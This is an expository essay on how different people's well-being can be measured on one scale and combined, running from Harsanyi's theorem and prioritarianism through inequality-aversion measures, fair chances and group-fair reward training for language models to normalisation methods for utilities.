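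One proposal for measuring gains in well-being assumes that well-being is happiness and that only finitely many levels of happiness lie between any two levels. The size of a gain is then the number of steps it covers. Another proposal also assumes that well-being is happiness, but takes the scale from whatever in the brain determines happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons or the concentration of a hormone. Nobody yet knows whether the brain supplies such a scale.

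The remaining attempt to fix the scale uses the same mathematics as the lottery approach but involves no lotteries. If the value of a life were a sum of separate contributions from health, housing, education and so on, requiring it to be written as a sum would fix the scale up to a change of unit and zero point. But this works only if the value of one component never depends on the others, which is implausible for these examples.

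To decide between the candidates, Greaves uses a standard idea in the philosophy of language, that a word refers to whatever makes most of what people say with it true or reasonable, with a preference for natural quantities over contrived ones. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale fits what people say well, because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking and so reflects how much each change matters. A scale based on steps or neurons might not, since many distinguishable levels could lie between two states that people regard as almost equally good. However, a physical scale may be more natural. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" either meant a quantity that matches von Neumann–Morgenstern utility or was indeterminate between such quantities and others. In both cases, Harsanyi at worst left a definition unstated.

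The indeterminacy reply implies that the two designers disagree only about how to use a word. The utilitarian designer has adopted Harsanyi's meaning and the prioritarian designer another, so their disagreement ends once each has written down a definition.

That verdict depends on whether both definitions are permissible, which varies with the resource. Greaves treats it as a platitude that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If w is money, the prioritarian designer's claim that well-being rises evenly with w contradicts the platitude, so his description is wrong even though "well-being" is vague. If w is the number of days without pain, it is much more plausible that each day adds the same amount of well-being, and the utilitarian designer has to justify denying it.

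Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, describes another way to make the labels definite. Prioritarians have struggled to say what quantity they give priority in, so many now define their view using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. She calls this technical prioritarianism and treats it as a different theory from the primitivist kind, which relies on a basic notion of well-being. On the technical definition, Ana's preferences about lotteries determine which label is right. If she is indifferent between 9 units and the toss between 16 and 4, √w is her utility and the shared function is a utilitarian sum, even if its designer calls it prioritarian. If she is indifferent between 10 units and that toss, w is her utility and the function is prioritarian. A drawback of this definition is that a prioritarian function must sometimes go against unanimous preferences about lotteries.

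### Fleurbaey and Mongin's defence

Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that well-being could be a quantity of its own, which Greaves denies, but they argue that Harsanyi's theorem is still relevant to utilitarianism. They imagine a nineteenth-century classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being and has never considered risk. They assume only one thing about her well-being numbers, which is that each person's numbers rank sure outcomes in the same order as that person's preferences. Their key assumption is that she could extend her ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions (the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference).

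A simplified version of the proof needs only two people, Ana and Ben. If one unit of well-being moves from Ben to Ana, the total is unchanged, so the classical utilitarian ranks the two outcomes equally. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represents the utilitarian's extended ranking, so this sum must also be unchanged. Ana's weighted gain in utility therefore equals Ben's weighted loss. The same holds if Ben starts at the same level and Ana starts at a different one. Ben's utility loss is the same in both cases, so Ana's utility gain must be too. An extra unit of well-being therefore adds the same amount to Ana's utility wherever she starts, which means her well-being and her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can differ only in unit and zero point. The argument needs a rich enough range of outcomes to make these comparisons possible, and the published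 proof states the exact conditions.

Anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. An earlier, more direct strategy added an axiom linking comparisons of gains to choices among coin tosses. Fleurbaey and Mongin reject that strategy because it assumed what it was supposed to prove. In their version, no single assumption makes the two scales coincide. They see only two ways to resist this conclusion. One is to deny that Harsanyi's conditions bear on utilitarian ethics, which they think no utilitarian would do. The other is to reject the conditions, as people who care about fair chances or distrust unanimity under risk do.

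This gives the utilitarian designer a good answer to Sen. If she believes in adding up well-being and accepts Harsanyi's conditions, and if Ana and Ben choose among lotteries as √w predicts, then √w is the only scale of well-being she can consistently use, apart from changes of unit and zero point.

The prioritarian designer can also resist the argument because it starts from someone who adds up well-being, which he does not do. Suppose he is right that well-being is w while people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is √w. A classical utilitarian must then rank (16, 4) equal to (10, 10), since both total 20. But the square roots sum to 6 for (16, 4) and 6.32 for (10, 10), so the classical utilitarian's ranking has no extension that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin would take this as a reason to doubt that well-being is w, but the prioritarian can take it as a reason to reject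 classical utilitarianism, especially since his own rule meets the conditions.

Responding to an unpublished version, Greaves objects to the whole approach, arguing that a symbol for "true" well-being has no interpretation until someone says what it refers to. But the theorem may still be useful to her, because it applies to any scale a classical utilitarian might have in mind. If the utilitarian would extend her ranking to lotteries in Harsanyi's way, that scale must match von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. This gives utilitarians a reason to define the indeterminate term "well-being" as Harsanyi did.

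Broome's position lies between these views. He does not think that Bernoulli's hypothesis is true by definition, but he doubts, in a passage that Greaves quotes, that we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another. In *Equality versus Priority* (2015), he therefore questions whether prioritarianism is intelligible. A prioritarian designer must be able to say "Ana would gain just as much as Ben, but her gain counts for less", which is a contradiction if the only definite measure of a gain is how much it counts.

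### Facts that would separate the two designers

An independent measure of well-being would give the sentence a meaning. Suppose that both designers came to accept the method of counting steps in happiness. If there were as many steps between 4 units and 9 as between 9 and 16, well-being would be √w. If the numbers of steps were in the ratio 5 to 7, it would be w. Each designer would keep their moral principle and revise the function to fit:

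| Finding | Utilitarian designer | Prioritarian designer |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being is √w | Keeps √w; (16, 4) and (9, 9) tie at 6 | Switches to the fourth root of w; (9, 9) wins, 3.46 to 3.41 |
| Well-being is w | Switches to w; (16, 4) wins, 20 to 18 | Keeps √w; (16, 4) and (9, 9) tie at 6 |

Either finding would make their systems differ, and in both cases the prioritarian designer's system would be more favourable to equality. So the designers have chosen different policies for responding to evidence, even though they have written the same function. But the two descriptions are interchangeable for a designer who has no view about well-being and picked the square root because its results looked reasonable.

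The utilitarian and priority-weighted sums can disagree in a new kind of case, even without any new measurement. Suppose the system starts to take health into account, and Ana's good health gives her 16 units of well-being while Ben's poor health gives him none. Ana has none of the resource, Ben has 9 units, and 7 more are available for one of them. The utilitarian designer adds health to √w. The extra units would add √7 = 2.65 to the score if Ana got them and √16 − √9 = 1 if Ben did, so Ana gets them. The prioritarian designer adds health to w before taking the square root. Ana would go from 16 to 23, which raises the score by 0.80, and Ben from 9 to 16, which raises it by 1, so Ben gets them. The utilitarian designer could restore agreement by assuming that good health makes the resource less useful to Ana, but without evidence for this, the designer would be changing the measure just to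 fit the ranking.

The utilitarian and prioritarian designers may also disagree about decisions that affect only one person. In a case from Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and must choose a treatment before she knows which. Treating the severe one would leave her with a well-being of 4 or 7, and treating the slight one with 2 or 10. The second treatment has the higher expected well-being, 6 against 5.5, but the first has the higher expected square root, 2.32 against 2.29. It seems odd to give priority to the worse off when nobody else is involved, and some prioritarians respond that their principle applies only to conflicts between people. A designer who agrees with them would drop the square root whenever a decision affects a single user. The utilitarian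 designer would keep it, since for her it describes what is good for that user. Broome points out that Otsuka and Voorhoeve assume Bernoulli's hypothesis. Without it, the safer treatment may also be better for Anandi, and the case gives the prioritarian designer no reason to drop the square root.

The designers also differ in how they can justify their choices to the people affected. Suppose Ana has more units than Ben and asks why the next one went to him. The utilitarian designer answers that Ben gains more from it, which Ana can dispute with evidence about how much she would have gained. The prioritarian designer answers that she would have gained just as much but Ben has less, so evidence that their gains are equal does not challenge this answer. A third answer draws on a theorem described in the encyclopedia, which shows that any priority-weighted ranking of sure outcomes is also a ranking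 by total well-being minus a measure of inequality. If well-being is w, (16, 4) could be scored as a total of 20 minus 2 for inequality, which ranks it equal to (9, 9). A designer who reasons this way would tell Ana that the gap between her and Ben is bad in itself.

If Greaves is right, the utilitarian designer's answer is incomplete until she specifies a scale. She can reply that she means the scale implied by Ana's and Ben's own choices among lotteries. Ana can check the part of that claim about her by considering what risks she would take, but this will not tell her how her units compare with Ben's.

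## What inequality aversion and fairness constraints require of the scale

A designer who treats inequality as bad in itself has to say what is unequal. Suppose an AI system can give everyone 2 of something, or give half the people 3 and the other half 1. Let Ana stand for the first half and Ben for the second, so the choice is between (2, 2) and (3, 1). The totals are equal, so maximising the sum favours neither. If the numbers are hours of tutoring, a clock is enough to confirm that (3, 1) is less equal. If they are utilities, saying that Ana has more than Ben in (3, 1) is an interpersonal comparison, and so is saying that a move to (2, 2) takes exactly as much from her as it gives him.

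### Inequality of resources and inequality of utility

The Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers of well-being from better-off to worse-off people, also has a version for resources. Under this version, an outcome improves when some of the resource moves from a person with more to a person with less, provided that none is lost and the gap between them shrinks. This version doesn't require utilities, whereas the version for utility requires levels and gains to be comparable between people.

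The sum of utilities satisfies a weaker form of the principle, which requires only that such a transfer not make things worse. Maximin ranks (2, 2) above (3, 1), but it ranks (5, 3, 1) and (4, 4, 1) equally because the transfer between them leaves the worst-off person's utility unchanged.

Equalising resources can make utilities less equal. Suppose an hour of tutoring is worth 1 to Ana and only 0.5 to Ben, who has a hearing impairment. If Ana has one hour and Ben has three, their utilities are 1 and 1.5. Moving an hour from Ben to Ana gives each of them two hours, but their utilities become 2 and 1, so the gap in utility doubles and now favours Ana. A designer who equalises hours avoids comparing Ana's utility with Ben's, but ignores that Ben gets less out of each hour.

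### Measuring aversion to inequality

Economists often express concern about inequality with a family of functions named after Anthony Atkinson. For positive utilities, the family scores an outcome as

(u₁^(1−ε) + … + uₙ^(1−ε)) / (1 − ε),

where ε is zero or more and measures aversion to inequality. At ε = 1 the formula breaks down, and the sum of logarithms takes its place. A convenient way to read the scores is to ask what equal level for everyone would be exactly as good as (3, 1).

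| ε | Rule | Equal level as good as (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum | 2 |
| 0.5 | Sum of square roots | 1.87 |
| 1 | Nash welfare | 1.73 |
| 2 | Sum of −1/u | 1.50 |
| 5 | Sum of −1/(4u⁴) | 1.19 |
| Towards infinity | Maximin | 1 |

At ε = 2, a designer would give up a quarter of the total to make everyone equal. This fraction is Atkinson's index of inequality.

The parameter also determines which of two unequal outcomes counts as more unequal. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, compares (10, 10, 10, 1) with (10, 1, 1, 1). Equalizing the second would require redistributing a larger share of the total, but in the first a single person bears the whole disadvantage, which Wei thinks may be especially bad. On Atkinson's index, (10, 1, 1, 1) is more unequal when ε is below 2, the two tie at ε = 2, and (10, 10, 10, 1) is more unequal when ε is above 2.

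Every rule with ε above 0 needs a fixed zero, and all of them except Nash welfare also need a shared unit. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten, the options (2, 2) and (3, 1) become (2, 20) and (3, 10). At ε = 2, the first option wins before the change and the second wins after it, because Ana now has the lower utility in both options and the rule gives more weight to gains at lower utility levels.

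Another family needs a fixed unit but not a fixed zero. It scores an outcome as −(1/κ) ln of the average of e^(−κu), which approaches the average utility as κ falls to zero and the minimum as κ grows. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, credit Park and colleagues with using it to combine rewards. Adding 10 to everyone's utility adds 10 to every score and changes no ranking. But with κ at 1, (3, 1) is as good as giving everyone 1.57, and if we double all utilities without adjusting κ, it is only as good as giving everyone 1.34 in the old unit. An option that gives everyone 1.5 therefore ranks below (3, 1) before the doubling and above it afterwards.

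Some ethical rules need a scale on which nothing is arbitrary. Hospitals usually give priority to the sickest patients, but many crisis guidelines favour those most likely to survive. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, model this shift with rules whose aversion to inequality rises with the level of welfare. In their simplest case, the score v of an outcome solves

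v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum.

Suppose one ventilator would raise a weak patient's chance of survival from 20% to 30%, or a strong patient's from 50% to 75%. Treating the strong patient scores 0.373 and treating the weak one scores 0.364, so the ventilator goes to the strong patient. If all these chances were a third higher, treating the strong patient would score 0.463 and treating the weak one 0.471, so the ventilator would go to the weak patient. This reversal makes sense only because survival probabilities have a natural 0 and 1.

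Solving for v also avoids a contradiction that can arise when the choice of rule depends on the welfare it produces. A hospital might instead use the average in a crisis and the minimum in normal times, and define a crisis as welfare below 0.4. With the original chances, the average favours the strong patient and yields welfare of 0.475, which is not a crisis, so the minimum should apply. But the minimum favours the weak patient and yields 0.3, which is a crisis, so the average should apply.

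### Floors, caps and penalties

A designer can also limit inequality by forbidding some outcomes. A floor forbids any outcome that leaves someone below a set level, and a cap forbids any outcome in which the gap exceeds a set size. The system then chooses the remaining outcome with the highest total. Alternatively, the designer can add a penalty for inequality to the objective, for example by subtracting a quarter of the gap from the total. The table compares this penalty with a floor of 1.5.

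| Options | Floor, then total | Total minus a quarter of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) or (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2), by 4 to 3.5 |
| (2, 2) or (6, 1.4) | (2, 2) | (6, 1.4), by 6.25 to 4 |
| (2, 2) or (2.6, 1.5) | (2.6, 1.5), by 4.1 to 4 | (2, 2), by 4 to 3.83 |
| (1.4, 1.4) or (5, 1.2) | No permitted option | (5, 1.2), by 5.25 to 2.8 |

The designs agree in the original example but disagree once the options change. Under the floor, no gain to Ana can make up for leaving Ben at 1.4, but inequality above the floor does not count against an option. When every option leaves someone below the floor, the designer needs another rule.

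A heavier penalty can produce the same choice as the floor on any one menu, but no penalty below 1 does so on every menu. Rejecting (6, 1) in favour of (2, 2) requires a penalty of more than 0.6 of the gap, and rejecting (100, 1) requires more than 0.98. At exactly 1 the objective is twice the lower utility, which is maximin, and above 1 it counts a gain to Ana as a loss even if Ben is unaffected. A cap on the gap, whatever its size, can also rule out such a gain. A cap of 1 even forbids (4, 2.5), although both people would be better off than under (2, 2).

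The designs also treat lotteries differently. A coin toss between (3, 1) and (1, 3) gives each person an expected utility of 2, so it meets a floor of 1.5 on expected utilities but breaks the same floor on outcomes. A strict floor on outcomes also rules out an option that gives (5, 5) except for a one-in-a-million chance of (5, 1), in favour of a sure (2, 2). Under the penalty, the risky option wins easily. A designer who finds the strict floor absurd here has to set an acceptable probability of breaking it, which is the kind of trade-off the floor was supposed to exclude.

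Who falls below a numerical floor also depends on each person's unit, even though changing the unit doesn't change anyone's preferences. With Ana at 3 and Ben at 1, only Ben is below a floor of 1.5. Doubling Ben's utilities puts him at 2, so nobody is below the floor. Multiplying Ana's by 0.4 instead puts her at 1.2, so both are below it.

This problem disappears if the designer names an outcome instead of a number, for instance by requiring that nobody be worse off than if the system had done nothing. Checking that requirement takes only each person's own ranking, so relabelling utilities doesn't affect it. But it protects people only relative to where they started, which does little for someone who started with almost nothing.

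| Requirement | What it needs from the scale |
|---|---|
| Nobody worse off than under a named fallback | Each person's ranking |
| Nobody below a common level | Comparable levels |
| Total minus a fraction of the gap | Comparable levels and gains |
| Cap of a fixed size on the gap | Comparable levels and gains, fixed unit |
| Nash welfare | Fixed zero for each person |
| Atkinson family, ε above 0 and not 1 | Fixed zero, shared unit |
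| Exponential family, fixed κ | Comparable levels and gains, fixed unit |

### Fair chances

Suppose a system can give an indivisible prize to Ana outright or toss a fair coin to decide between her and Ben. The prize is worth 4 to whoever receives it, and the other person gets 0. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, used a case of this kind to argue against the premise that the group's preferences satisfy independence. If Ana and Ben count equally, (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally good, and independence then makes any lottery between them as good as either. Diamond objected that the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

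Whether a concern for equality supports Diamond depends on when the system applies it. In an ex post evaluation, the system scores how people end up and then averages the scores. In an ex ante evaluation, it calculates each person's expected utility and then scores those expectations. The table uses sums of square roots.

| Option | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) for certain | 2 | 2 |
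| Even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 2 | 2.83 |
| (2, 2) for certain | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Tossing for the prize does not raise the ex post score, but it raises the ex ante score so much that the toss ranks equal to (2, 2), where everyone ends up with something. Averaging the two scores puts the toss at 2.41, between the other options, which seems the most natural order.

Each approach gives up one of Harsanyi's premises. A sum with equal weights keeps them all but scores all three options at 4. The ex post approach keeps expected utility for the group but can go against a preference that everyone shares. For example, a toss between (3, 1) and (1, 3) gives each person an expected utility of 2, so both prefer it to a certain 1.9 each, but the certain option has the higher ex post score, 2.76 to 2.73.

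The ex ante approach accommodates the preference for the toss but violates independence, which makes it unstable. After Ana wins the toss, giving her the prize scores 2, while tossing again scores 2.83. A system that recalculates after each toss will keep tossing and never award the prize unless it takes into account that Ben has already had his chance.

Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality, because people who choose on behalf of others have at least as much reason to follow the axioms of rational choice as people who choose for themselves. On this view, a coin toss can be valuable for its effects, such as less resentment or less room for favouritism, but those effects should be counted in people's utilities.

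This is a good answer to a planner who keeps tossing. It is less effective against one who treats "Ben lost a fair draw" and "Ben never had a chance" as different outcomes, since that planner can satisfy independence and still prefer the toss. But if Ben cares only about the prize, the planner violates Pareto indifference by ranking one outcome above the other when both give Ben 0 and Ana 4.

A designer who wants an AI system to value fair chances must make this choice explicitly. Reinforcement learning averages scores, so it is ex post unless the score also depends on how the result came about.

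### An objective based on human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build inequality aversion into an AI system's objective but measure power instead of utility. The system doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. For each person h, it considers a wide set of possible goals and estimates the probability C, discounted for delay, that h would attain a goal if they pursued it. The person's power is

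Iₕ = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over goals and ζ is above 1, so that reliable goals count for more. Someone who can choose among k goals, and attain any of them for certain and without delay, has log₂ k bits of power. The power of everyone together is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ),

where the sum runs over people and ξ is above 0. The full objective also averages over time and uncertainty, with separate parameters for aversion to each.

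Here the designer makes people comparable by counting goals. Heitzig and Potham point out that C runs from 0 to 1 for everyone, which avoids the arbitrary units of utility functions and "utility monsters". Their axioms also treat all goals alike and all people alike. Ana's 2 bits therefore equal Ben's 2 bits by construction, however much either cares about the goals.

The scale still depends on the system's model of the world. If the model starts to distinguish two versions of each outcome Ben can bring about, and he can choose between them, his power rises by one bit even though nothing in his life has changed. Heitzig and Potham list the model's level of detail and the choice of goals among the things that could go wrong.

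The formula for P follows from the axioms. If the ranking of outcomes that differ only in two people's power doesn't depend on a third person's unchanged power, P must be an increasing function of a sum of terms f(Iₕ). Discounting every capability by the same factor subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, and one axiom requires that this not affect the ranking, so f must be linear or exponential. The Pigou–Dalton principle, applied to bits, then rules out linear functions, as well as exponentials that favour inequality, which leaves f(I) = −2^(−ξI).

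One consequence is strong protection for people with little power. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, then reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any increase for k others who start at 1 bit. With ξ = 3, for example, taking away one person's last binary choice outweighs any gain in power for seven such people. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may seem extreme but connect it to the idea of minimal individual rights.

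If the running example is now measured in bits and ξ = 1, 2 bits for each person gives P = 1, while 3 bits for Ana and 1 for Ben gives P = 0.68. In goals, this is a choice between (4, 4) and (8, 2), so P is higher for the equal option even though its total is smaller. Applied to these numbers of goals, the formula for P belongs to the Atkinson family with ε = 1 + ξ. Any permitted ξ therefore makes the system more averse to inequality in goals than Nash welfare is. Part of that aversion comes from the logarithm, whatever the value of ξ, as part of it came from the square root for the utilitarian designer.

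The objective gives some weight to fair chances, because Ben's power before a toss includes his chance of winning. But the preference for reliable goals works against this. Suppose each person has one goal they are sure to attain and only one other goal, the prize. With ζ = 2 and almost no discounting, making Ana certain to get the prize gives a higher P before the award than a coin toss does if ξ = 1, but a lower P if ξ = 3.

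Heitzig and Potham also work out how such a system would behave in small stylised models. It would usually split resources equally, and would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, since its permanent loss would reduce their power. They say a designer could instead use the measure as a constraint, requiring that long-term power not fall below its starting level, but warn that there may be no available action that satisfies it.

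### Maximin training on group rewards

The usual way to protect a minority in language-model training is to fit a separate reward model to each group. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves a result about why averaging fails minorities. Suppose a change to the model raises one group's reward from 2 to 3 and lowers the other's from 2 to 1. The average stays at 2 if the groups are equal in size, but rises to 2.8 if the group that loses is a tenth of the population. In that case, training on the average makes the change. Training on the minimum does not, because the minimum falls from 2 to 1.

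*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) turned maximin into a training method. The method starts with several reward models, then alternates between assigning each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices and refitting each model to its group of annotators. It then trains the language model, at each step finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

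In one experiment, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with conflicting tastes. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the majority was ten times larger. On another dataset, GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's:

| Training | Majority group | Minority group |
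|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 56.0% | 45.0% |
| Single reward, 1 to 1 | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Maximin | 57.8% | 55.6% |

The minority gained about ten points compared with the lopsided single reward, and the majority lost nothing. In this experiment, the groups' interests conflicted less than a choice between (2, 2) and (3, 1) would suggest.

Finding the group with the lowest reward requires comparing reward levels across separately fitted models, but people's choices between responses don't determine each model's zero point. If Ana's group has a reward of 3 and Ben's group has a reward of 1, training to raise the lowest reward favors Ben's group. Adding 3 to every reward for Ben's group fits the same choices equally well, but it raises that group's reward to 4, so training then favors Ana's group.

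The method also depends on how the developer draws the groups. Halpern and colleagues report that developers usually group people by demographics or inferred preferences. If one group contains both halves of the population in the running example, its average is 2 under either option, so maximin across groups is unaffected by the inequality inside it.

Srewa and colleagues avoid the problem of choosing a zero point by scoring every group with the same formula. Their groups are countries or American demographic groups, and a group's reward, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the model reproduces the group's predicted answers to survey questions. This makes the scores comparable as measures of accuracy, though a score of 0.8 need not matter equally to every group. They weight each group by its past scores rather than training only on the worst-served group. A group whose running average is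 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times that group's weight.

For the model Gemma-2-2B on surveys of global attitudes, the worst-served country scored 0.843 and the average was 0.861, both higher than with maximin training. Maximising the minimum directly therefore did not produce the highest minimum, possibly because each step discards useful information from the other groups' rewards. But with the smallest model tested, on American surveys, maximin reached a higher average, 0.823 against 0.780.

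In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) define a group's distortion as the average utility it could get from its own best fixed mix of responses, divided by the average utility it actually gets. Changing the unit for a whole group does not change this ratio, so the method needs no shared unit between groups. It does need a shared unit within each group and a meaningful zero.

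Their system can also give different users different responses, which reduces the conflict. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gives everyone the same mix. But the group with the highest distortion may not be the worst off. Suppose Ana's group gets a utility of 3 and could have had 6, while Ben's gets 1 and could have had no more. The distortions are 2 and 1, so Ana's group has the stronger claim under this measure, even though Ben's group has less.

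Developers can apply a welfare function at other stages too. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses one to decide whose feedback to collect next, and contrasts this with earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, who trained models on the sum, Nash welfare and maximin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that methods like maximin training make the rule for combining people's preferences more explicit than pooling does.

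### How averse to inequality people are

None of these methods determines how large ε should be. A designer could ask the people affected. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) did this with 300 people in Britain, chosen to match the population by age, sex and party. Participants read descriptions of five lives and rated each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

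Participants then faced two kinds of gamble over these lives. In the personal gamble, they chose between a middling life for certain and a medical treatment that would lead to either a better life or a worse one. In the societal gamble, they acted as policymakers and chose between the same life for everyone and a policy that would benefit some people and harm others, without knowing which group they would be in. The chance of the worse life started at one in two and fell in steps until the participant accepted the gamble or the chance reached one in a million.

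The point of acceptance shows how much a loss counts relative to a gain. Someone who is indifferent when a fifth of people lose and four-fifths win treats the loss as four times as large as the gain. The median ratio was 2.2 for personal gambles and 4.0 for societal ones, excluding gambles that involved death. Cooper and colleagues found that 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality in society. Aversion to inequality did not correlate significantly with political views.

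A typical participant would therefore prefer 2 for everyone to 3 for half and 1 for the other half, if those were steps on this scale. But no single ε fits the answers. In all three societal gambles between neighbouring lives without death, the median participant switched when between a tenth and a fifth of people would lose. With 0 on the satisfaction scale as the zero point, the ratio of loss to gain shrinks as lives improve under any fixed ε, and no ε keeps it within the observed range for both the worst and the best lives. The exponential family, under which equal steps always have the same ratio, fits these medians better.

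The study is also relevant to the claim that inequality is bad only because people are averse to risk. If so, people who did not know their own place in society should have treated the two kinds of gamble alike, but 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. This is evidence about people's attitudes, and they may have been reluctant to impose losses on others rather than averse to unequal results as such. Some of the measured aversion may also come from people exaggerating small probabilities.

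To combine participants' answers, Cooper and colleagues had to put the participants' utility curves on one scale. They divided each curve by its standard deviation over the current British distribution of life satisfaction, which they describe as giving each person equal voting power. Average life satisfaction in Britain was 7.45, but the distribution was only as good as everyone having 6.53 according to the mean of the societal curves, or 5.69 according to the median curve. Across the personal and societal curves, this equivalent level was between 0.46 and 1.76 below the average. Correcting for people's typical exaggeration of small probabilities shrinks the gap to between 0.30 and 0.74.

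## Ways to put different people's utilities on one scale

Cooper and colleagues divided each participant's utility curve by its standard deviation, choosing units that could not be found in the participants' answers. Better information about preferences would not have helped because, as Narens and Skyrms note, even two people who know each other's preferences perfectly cannot learn each other's units from those preferences. Economists and philosophers have tried to base the units on the spread of each person's utilities, the limits of perception, money or imagination.

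### Range and variance

Range normalisation, or the zero-one rule, sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's have the same variance. The designer then adds up the results in both cases.

The two can produce different winners. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must pick an hour for a meeting. The first three columns of numbers give their utilities on the range scale.

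| Hour | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total, range | Total, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.29 |
| Noon | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 5 p.m. | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 4.51 |

The range scale selects 8 a.m., while the variance scale selects 5 p.m. Ben's standard deviation is 0.41, compared with 0.47 for Ana and 0.46 for Carla, because his middle option lies halfway between his other two. Dividing his utilities by this smaller number gives his preference for 5 p.m. more weight.

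*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends scaling everyone's utilities to equal variance because this gives everyone "equal say". The article is mainly about how to weigh moral theories against one another, but its arguments are meant to apply to people too. Someone who is indifferent between all options doesn't affect which one has the highest total, so one can measure a person's say by how far their utilities are from being all equal. Equal say then requires equal variance if distance means ordinary straight-line distance, or equal range if it means the largest single deviation. A separate argument, based on how much a person can expect to gain from a little extra weight in the sum, also supports equal variance.

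The difference can be large. Suppose there are a hundred options. Ana values half of them at 1 and half at 0, while Ben values one at 1, one at 0 and the other 98 at very nearly 0.5. On the range scale, Ben has almost no influence over choices among the 98. Variance normalisation makes his utility differences about seven times as large relative to Ana's. This seems fairer if the range scale gave him too little influence, but not if he really cares less than Ana about most decisions.

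### Adding an option nobody wants

Now add a midnight slot to the menu, which all three people rank last. On the scales above, its utility is −1 for Ana and Carla and −0.25 for Ben. Resetting everyone's worst option to 0 gives new scores:

| Hour | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Noon | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 p.m. | 0.5 | 1 | 0.975 | 2.475 |
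| Midnight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The winner changes from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., although nobody's preferences have changed and nobody would choose midnight. The gap between the two hours has halved for Ana but shrunk only to 0.8 for Ben, because midnight is not much worse for him than 8 a.m.

The variance scale has a different weakness, which is that adding a duplicate option can change the winner. Suppose the menu gains a second 5 p.m. room instead of a midnight option, and nobody cares which room they use. The range scale stays the same, but the standard deviations change, and 8 a.m. now wins on the variance scale by 4.70 to 4.68. A designer can prevent this by making the two rooms share one option's weight, but must then decide which options count as the same.

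Peitler and Schlag (2024) prove in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that a range scale follows from a small change to Arrow's conditions. They require the group's ranking to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, strong Pareto and anonymity. They also separate two restrictions that Arrow had combined: that preferences about options outside the menu must not affect the ranking (what they call independence of irrelevant alternatives), and that removing an option must not affect how the group ranks the rest (menu independence). No rule satisfies all five conditions.

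Their theorem uses a weaker form of menu independence. Removing an option has to leave the ranking of the others unchanged only if the option is "comparable", meaning that each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the remaining options. The second room is comparable, but midnight is not, because it is worse for everyone than anything else on the menu. If there are n people and at least 2n + 4 possible options, the only rule that meets the weakened conditions ranks options by the sum of utilities, with each person's utilities scaled to run from 0 to 1 on the current menu.

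The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the group's score a weighted sum of individual utilities. For three people, it adds three options, each as good as the best on the menu for one person and as bad as the worst for the other two. These options differ only in whom they favour, and anonymity and the other conditions together imply that they tie. Each option's score is the favoured person's weight, so the weights must be equal. The extra options are comparable to those on the menu, so removing them doesn't change the weights.

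Peitler and Schlag also prove a theorem that keeps menu independence and weakens the other restriction. Each person's scale then covers every possible option, available or not. They motivate this with an example from Pearce. Four children out of five prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys each and y only 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure. If the scales cover only x and y, the gap between the two options fills every child's scale, and x wins by 4 to 1. If the scales also cover possible outcomes in which one of the other four children dies, the extra toy is a tiny fraction of each of those four children's scales, and y wins.

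Computing scales separately for each menu can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With only two options, everyone who has a preference scores one option 1 and the other 0, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote, which can cycle. The article on statistical normalisation shows that every method of this kind has the same problem when applied menu by menu, so it recommends computing the scale across all the decisions that might arise, weighted by their probability. This also allows some decisions to matter more to one person than to another, but few designers could list all the possible decisions or their probabilities.

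### Hausman's argument about bounded utility

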